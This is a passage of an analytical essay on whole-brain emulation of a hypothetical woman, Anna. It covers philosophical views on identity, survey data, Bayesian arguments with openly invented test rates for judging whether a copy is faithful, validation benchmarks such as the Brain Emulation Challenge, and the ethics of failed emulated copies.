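The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth went further in a workshop talk that Wiley summarised. He argued that if the mind is computational, there is nothing more to know about an imperfect copy than how good it is, and that whether it is good enough depends on who is judging. On this view, if the emulation kept all of Anna's memories except those of one summer, there would be nothing else to discover about whether she had survived, and she would have to decide how much that summer mattered to her.

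Hayworth (2010) argues in *Killed by bad philosophy* that a person does not depend on continuous brain activity and can survive in stored memories, skills and habits. His evidence is an operation for aneurysms (weak, bulging blood vessels) deep in the brain. Surgeons cool the patient's brain to about 10°C and stop the circulation for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, but hundreds of patients have gone on to live normal lives. The operation is good evidence that brain activity can stop and restart, but weaker evidence about emulation, because the patient wakes with the same brain.

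He also imagines an engineer, John, who is about to enter a perfect copying machine. A researcher will prick one of the two resulting Johns with a pin, and John agrees that it makes no difference which. After the copying, the John chosen for the pin is frightened and the other is relieved. Hayworth thinks this inconsistency shows that our instincts about the self are illogical, since the two men differ only in trivial ways. But the frightened John has good reason to be afraid, because he is the one who will feel the pin. Anna could similarly accept that an emulation would be exactly like her and still fear the scan.

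The opposing view is that the scan would kill Anna and leave a copy behind. Catherine Liang, one of the researchers in the McGovern Institute article, warns of catastrophic risks if uploading merely copies consciousness while the original person dies. If the scan left Anna unharmed, most people would say that she was still in the room and that the emulation was somebody else. Destroying her brain would not improve the emulation, so it is hard to see how it could turn the emulation into her. Wiley would answer that the harmless scan creates two branches that both continue her life, and that the destructive scan leaves one of them.

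Parfit and Hayworth assume that there is nothing more about identity to discover. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is less certain. Before biologists understood DNA, people might reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being treated as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many families and courts care about. Kent suggests that a future theory of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about identity, for example that an ordinary computer cannot continue a person's life. He thinks nobody can rule this out, though he does not claim it is likely.

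### What people expect before the scan

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them one day. They asked whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would revive the respondent and allow their experience to continue. Of the 22 who replied, 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
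| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 |
| Lean towards thinking that it would | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards thinking that it would not | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 |

Most of the 22 came through a conference and the organisers' contacts, so they were not a random sample of practitioners, and some had careers or companies that depended on the field. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for yes could be anywhere from about 52% to 87%. The question also allowed for brain-like hardware if necessary, so a supporter of integrated information theory could have answered yes while believing that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious.

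Philosophers are more evenly divided about a related case. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% thought a person who used a teletransporter like Parfit's would die, and 35.2% thought the person would survive. Both results show that people who have thought about the question still disagree, but neither is evidence of what would happen to Anna.

### What the copy would say afterwards

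One of the biostasis practitioners explained why the first successful emulation could not settle the matter by telling everyone whether it had survived. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving in this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of someone with philosophical objections would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

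The reasoning can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the copy says "I survived" = odds before × P(it says so if Anna survived) / P(it says so if she did not)

If Anna expected to survive, a faithful copy would almost certainly say that it had survived, whether or not she had. The probability of that statement is close to 1 either way, so it does not change the odds that she survived. The copy's insistence that it is conscious is equally uninformative, because it has copied Anna's habit of saying so and would say so whether Chalmers's or Tononi's theory was correct.

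What the copy says about its survival can still be evidence about whether it is faithful. If Anna had always believed that the scan would kill her, and the emulation said within a minute of starting that it had survived, her family should suspect a fault. The same claim would be less suspicious after several months, because Anna might also have changed her mind in the emulation's position.

Hayworth predicts that after a few successful procedures, asking whether an uploaded person is really the same person will seem as silly as asking it about someone with a transplanted heart. He may be right about what people will come to believe, but emulations of people who expected to survive would be just as convincing if all the originals had died.

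## Which standard can justify trust, and for what purpose?

Passing a test is evidence that Anna's emulation is faithful only if faithful copies pass more often than unfaithful ones. Nobody knows how often either kind would pass, so the table uses invented rates to show how much the two standards could differ as evidence.

| Test | Faithful copies that pass | Unfaithful copies that pass |
|---|---|---|
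| Friends-and-family test | 95% | 60% |
| Structural validation | 90% | 5% |

### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose the engineers start with 10% confidence that a copy is faithful, as if they knew that 100 of 1,000 copies were faithful. In the friends-and-family test, 95 of the faithful copies pass, but so do 540 of the 900 unfaithful ones. Of the 635 copies that pass, 95 are faithful, or about 15%. The same calculation gives the other results.

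| Result | Chance that the copy is faithful |
|---|---|
| Passes the friends-and-family test | 15% |
| Fails the friends-and-family test | 1.4% |
| Passes structural validation | 67% |
| Fails structural validation | 1.2% |
| Passes both | 76% |
| Passes structural validation but fails with the family | 20% |

On these figures, the family's approval adds little to the experts' verdict, raising confidence from 67% to 76%. The family's rejection matters much more, lowering confidence from 67% to 20%.

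The last two rows assume that the tests' errors are independent, so that a bad copy that has fooled the experts is no more likely than any other bad copy to fool the family. This may be wrong. If an emulation's synapses strengthened slightly too much with each new memory, it might seem perfect to both experts and relatives in its first week. If most of the bad copies that pass structural validation had faults like this, and 95% of those bad copies also convinced the family, the family's approval would leave confidence at 67%. If the experts instead tended to miss faults that relatives are good at noticing, and only 30% of the bad copies that passed structural validation convinced the family, two passes would raise confidence to 86%.

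It therefore helps to combine tests that have different weaknesses. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a suite of benchmarks, including whether the emulation predicts neural activity, behaves like the animal in a virtual body, and responds correctly when experimenters disturb particular neurons. They do not expect any single benchmark to settle what counts as a successful emulation.

### What else could the copy be?

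The invented rates apply to all unfaithful copies together, but a test may easily expose one kind and miss another. If a company offers Anna's family a system of unknown origin, the main worry is that it is an imitator. If witnesses saw engineers build it from her scan, the main worry is that it is a damaged near-copy, with most of her memories and dispositions but lacking something important.

Nearly every faithful copy and almost no imitators would pass the earlier test of twenty private questions. But a near-copy that could still answer 70% of such questions correctly would pass 89% of the time. The next table adds invented rates for structural validation and again starts from 10% confidence.

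| Test passed | Confidence if the alternative is an imitator | Confidence if the alternative is a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty private questions | 99.9% | 11% |
| Structural validation, which 90% of faithful copies, 1% of imitators and 40% of near-copies pass | 91% | 20% |

Private questions are excellent for exposing an imitator if the answers are unrecorded, but they are almost useless for detecting moderate damage. A witnessed record of every step from the scan to the running program would also rule out an ordinary imitator, without any test of the copy. It would not show whether the copy was damaged, so the experts' comparison would have to be fine enough to detect that.

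### Validating the method

Hospital staff test a steriliser by putting hardy bacterial spores through it and checking that none survive. They then trust the instruments that go through the same process, because checking an instrument for bacteria just before an operation would risk contaminating it. Similarly, engineers could test an emulation method on brains for which they know the right answer, and rely on its record when they apply it to Anna.

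A method's good record raises the engineers' starting confidence. If the method had succeeded often enough for them to start at 90%, a pass in structural validation would raise their confidence to 99.4%. A later failure with the family would reduce it only to about 95%, instead of 20%.

Such a record takes many trials to build. If a method succeeded in all 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The engineers would need about 300 consecutive successes to lower that limit to 1%. The trials would also have to resemble Anna's case, since a method that works on flies may fail on a human cortex.

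Counting human copies as successes because they passed the two tests would be circular, since the reliability of those tests is in doubt. The engineers need systems for which someone independently knows the correct answer, such as computer chips. Wiley describes a talk on the work of Ken Shirriff, who photographs chips layer by layer, works out their circuits and models them in software. One chip took longer to add up to larger totals. An observer might have guessed from the delays that it reached each total through repeated additions, and the reconstruction of its circuits confirmed this. A chip's designers could also check such a reconstruction against their plans, but no plans exist for a brain.

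Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. One step already has some support. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the tissue with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

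Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench as one of the most advanced benchmarks for whole brains. Entrants see ten seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. However, a program can learn to predict recordings without reproducing the circuit that generated them. The recordings also contain only one measurement per second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes.

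### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Computer vision researchers made rapid progress by competing on ImageNet, a set of more than 14 million photographs that people had labelled by content. The Simons Foundation (2021) reports that a comparable benchmark is much harder to establish in neuroscience. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a dog, but according to Carboncopies, it is very difficult to judge how well a method turns brain data into a working emulation when there is no known correct result to compare it with.

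The foundation's proposed solution, which it describes in Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, is to make artificial brains whose ground truth the organisers know. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software grows a piece of virtual brain tissue containing a circuit that performs some function, such as storing a memory.
2. The software produces the kind of microscope images and recordings that a laboratory might obtain from real tissue.
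3. Entrants use these data to build a working model, without being told what the circuit does.
4. The organisers give the model and the original circuit the same inputs and compare their behaviour. They also compare the wiring and list the changes that would make the two match.

The challenge therefore combines both standards. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* calls the test of function the most important part of the score and gives less weight to whether each neuron is right. Entrants can practise on a few circuits whose answers are public. One has seven neurons and fires when exactly one of two inputs is active.

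| Input A | Input B | Correct output | Output if inhibition is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No spike | No spike |
| On | Off | Spike | Spike |
| Off | On | Spike | Spike |
| On | On | No spike | Spike |

In one practice circuit, a model with perfect wiring but slightly weak inhibition could give the right output in three cases out of four and still have lost the function that matters. A second circuit stores seven patterns of activity, each representing a place in a maze. In a third, neurons briefly hold a pattern without changing their synapses, so an entrant who copied the connections but not the neurons' electrical properties would fail to reproduce this ability.

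Carboncopies admits that some of its assumptions about how neurons represent information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete, and suggests treating the virtual tissue as if it came from a newly discovered species related to a familiar one. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success. If a method cannot recover a small circuit from the designers' own data, it should not be trusted with Anna. Even a method that recovers what the designers put in might still miss a mechanism in her brain that no designer knew to include.

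The challenge has not yet produced this kind of evidence. Carboncopies (2025) had not launched it when the foundation's December 2025 newsletter came out, and in July 2026 the entry page, *Take The Challenge*, was still marked as under construction. The foundation does not appear to have published any entrant's results. Its newsletter also stated that there was no validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

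### A blinded memory test

An experiment on animals could test the whole method on real brains. A trainer tosses a coin for each of ten mice to decide whether to teach it to look for food in the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze. A second team scans the brains and builds the emulations without knowing what the trainer taught each mouse. A third team, which doesn't know either, puts the emulations in a virtual maze and records which way they turn. The trainer then reveals which arm each mouse was taught to search.

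If the memories had not survived, each emulation would have a 50% chance of turning the correct way, and the chance that all ten would do so is 1 in 1,024. A model of a generic mouse could not do better than chance, because a coin flip determined what each animal learned. An imitator would have no record of the training. The experiment would therefore test whether the method copies individuals, which Eon's fly could not show.

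An emulation could still pass the test despite considerable damage. A strong, simple memory might survive errors that destroyed weaker ones, so the trainer should also include lessons that some mice had barely learned or had since forgotten. A faithful emulation of one of those mice should be as uncertain as the mouse was. Experts would also have to check that the second team had not read the answer from the scan and programmed the emulation to turn that way.

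No laboratory appears to have done this experiment in any animal. Even reading a memory from a scan, without building an emulation, remains an unsolved problem. In December 2025 Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation were still offering $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses alone. A month earlier they had given four $25,000 awards for promising papers. Participants at the award event were still debating what makes a memory "non-trivial" and whether the winner must also find the circuit the brain uses to read it.

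### Replacing part of a brain

Researchers have tested replacements for part of the brain's function in living animals and people. In 2018, Dong Song of the University of Southern California presented work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. According to Wiley's summary, Song's team recorded firing patterns in rats that had learned to press particular levers and modelled them mathematically. After the rats had forgotten the task, the researchers stimulated their neurons with the recorded pattern, and the rats again behaved as though they remembered.

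The pattern seems to matter, because Song says ordinary deep brain stimulation can make the hippocampus work worse. His team had also begun experiments with people trying to remember abstract images. Wiley calls the early results encouraging but gives no figures.

A prosthesis is easier to validate than a whole-brain emulation because doctors can switch it off and on in the same patient, without telling the patient, and see whether memory changes. But Song's device used recordings of firing patterns, so it is more like an imitation of one brain region than a copy built from a scan. The rest of the brain may also compensate for the device's mistakes. The rat experiments support the idea that electronics can take over part of a brain region's work, but they are weak evidence that a scan contains everything needed to copy a person.

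### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard

Let p be the chance that a copy is faithful, A the cost of accepting an unfaithful copy, and R the cost of rejecting a faithful one. On average, accepting the copy costs (1 − p) × A and rejecting it costs p × R. Accepting is better if

p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting a copy is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, 50% confidence is enough to accept it, and on the invented figures a copy that passed structural validation would meet that threshold. If wrongly accepting is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%, and even a copy that passed both tests would fall short.

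Anna has to decide before the scan, when there is no copy to test by either standard, so she needs evidence about the method. The satisfaction of earlier customers' copies would not help her much, since a copy would be satisfied if the original had expected to survive.

Suppose Anna would value a faithful copy's life as much as her own. If she had a month to live and the copy could live for 40 years, she would break even with about a 0.2% chance that the copy was faithful. However, Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might suffer from new kinds of mental disorder. If Anna considered a damaged copy as bad as losing ten years of life, the break-even chance would rise to about 20%. If she were instead healthy, with 40 years ahead of her and a copy that could live for 80, it would be about 56%, still counting a damaged copy as a ten-year loss. She could also improve her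 position by stating in advance what would count as failure and what should happen to a copy that failed.

Anna's relatives decide after the scan, and the evidence they need depends on what they want. If her sister wants only someone to talk to who reminds her of Anna, her own impression is nearly all the evidence she needs. If she wants to know whether the system is a copy of Anna's mind, she could make a serious mistake by confiding in an imitator or by abandoning someone who remembers their childhood together. She should first ask for proof that the system came from Anna's scan, and then for the experts' report. If she feels that something is wrong, she and the experts should investigate it.

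An employer who needs only Anna's work can test the system on that work. If Anna designed bridges, the employer can give the system old projects whose results are known, have engineers check its new designs, and stop using it if it does badly. An imitator that passed would be good enough, and so would an emulation that had forgotten Anna's wedding. Simpler models may also be adequate. At the workshop that Wiley summarised, Jonathan Gornet described a model of a fly's motion-detecting circuit that ran 40 times faster after he reduced each branching neuron to a single function, with almost no change in behaviour. But an employer who needed the system for rare emergencies, such as an airline, could not test it on enough real cases and would have more reason to examine how it worked.

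A court's standard would depend on the case. In a dispute over Anna's will, a judge might ask the copy what Anna meant by an ambiguous clause. The copy's overall fidelity would matter less than whether other evidence supported this one memory. English civil courts generally decide on the balance of probabilities, which means more than 50%, while criminal courts require much greater certainty. Confidence of 76% might therefore be enough for a civil court but should not be enough for a criminal one. Whether the copy could inherit Anna's house is a separate question, because it depends on whether even a perfect copy legally counts as Anna.

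A court would also need evidence about the particular copy, because a technician could mix up two scans even when using a method with an excellent record. If the copy were defective, the court might have to decide who was responsible. Linssen and Koene argue that the law should settle liability for defects that arise during uploading, or later from running an emulation at too low a fidelity.

### Can outsiders trust the experts?

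Anna's family cannot tell whether a set of spike correlations is good enough, so under structural validation they have to trust experts whose work they cannot check. Those experts may have reasons to be lenient. Linssen and Koene expect companies to compete by offering emulations of different quality at different prices, and each company would prefer tests that its own product passes. If an emulation could run only on one company's hardware, an independent laboratory might be unable to examine it.

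Independent experts would also be hard to find. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Philip Shiu, for example, led the work on the fly brain model, co-authored their report, and is involved in Eon Systems. This isn't improper, but it shows how easily the same people could build emulations, set the standards and judge the results. Outsiders also often lack the data to repeat the analysis. Experts who spoke to Zanichelli's team assumed that less than 5% of existing neural recordings are public.

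The Carboncopies Foundation responded to Eon's announcement by calling for peer review, open-source code and data that others can audit. It fears that exaggerated claims could damage trust in the whole field, as the 1989 cold fusion announcement damaged an area of physics. But Carboncopies has its own interests, since it runs the Brain Emulation Challenge and advertises due diligence services on its home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*. People connected with it, including Koene, Linssen and Wiley, also produced much of the published work on validating human emulations.

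These problems call for safeguards, but they do not make the family's verdict more accurate. Somebody other than the builder should choose and pay the examiners, and a rival laboratory should look for faults. Blinded memory tests also have the advantage that laypeople can understand them. Even if Anna's sister knows nothing about synapses, she can see that getting ten out of ten coin tosses right is unlikely to be luck.

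### What might the experts miss?

Even honest, independent experts may measure the wrong things. They could approve an emulation of Anna that matched her wiring, spikes and test scores but no longer laughed at its own jokes, because nobody had recorded whatever made her do so. Her brother might notice the difference within an hour.

In his 2018 talks, Koene proposed that an emulation should both have the right neural fingerprint and behave as the person did in tests taken before the brain was preserved. The experts could treat a complaint from the family as a hypothesis to test. They could play the emulation old recordings of family jokes and compare its responses with any recordings they had made of Anna's brain, run the emulation with smaller time steps, or try a different voice and face. If the laughter returned with a better voice, the fault was probably in the equipment. If it returned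 with smaller time steps, the experts would have found an error that their other measurements had missed.

If the experts find no explanation, they should lower their confidence without assuming that the brother is right, since he may be grieving or reacting to the strangeness of meeting his sister on a screen. A lack of objections from the family also shouldn't reassure anyone about things that Anna never showed them.

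### What happens to copies that fail?

Strict standards could cause harm that the formula above leaves out. Koene's cycle of testing and correction could take many rounds, and if the models are conscious, rejecting nineteen versions of Anna to obtain a twentieth might mean ending nineteen lives. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems the field has to face.

Failing a test of fidelity would not make a copy less of a person. An emulation that had lost Anna's childhood and become short-tempered would be a poor copy of Anna, but it might be as capable of suffering as she was. The tests can therefore determine whether her family should accept it as a copy of her, but not whether anyone may delete it. Even correcting it could be controversial, because the emulation might like its own character and object to becoming more like Anna.

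Developers could reduce the problem by finding as many faults as possible before they run a complete human emulation. They could practise on synthetic tissue, then test single neurons and small circuits. They could also pause and store a failed copy instead of deleting it, so that it could be repaired or restarted later. Storage would postpone the decision, though. If a copy asked not to be paused, developers would need a good reason to refuse.

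Testing on animals first would protect people but harm animals. The blinded memory test would kill ten mice and create ten emulated mice that might also feel hunger or fear. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. The principle would suggest treating each emulated mouse in this experiment with the care owed to a real one.

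Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* calls for deciding who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology matures. The answer is unclear for a failed copy of Anna, because her family may not want the copy, the company may not want to pay for its care, and Anna, who asked for the scan, is dead. Before scanning anyone, a company should therefore have to show that it has the money and the legal duty to look after copies that nobody accepts.
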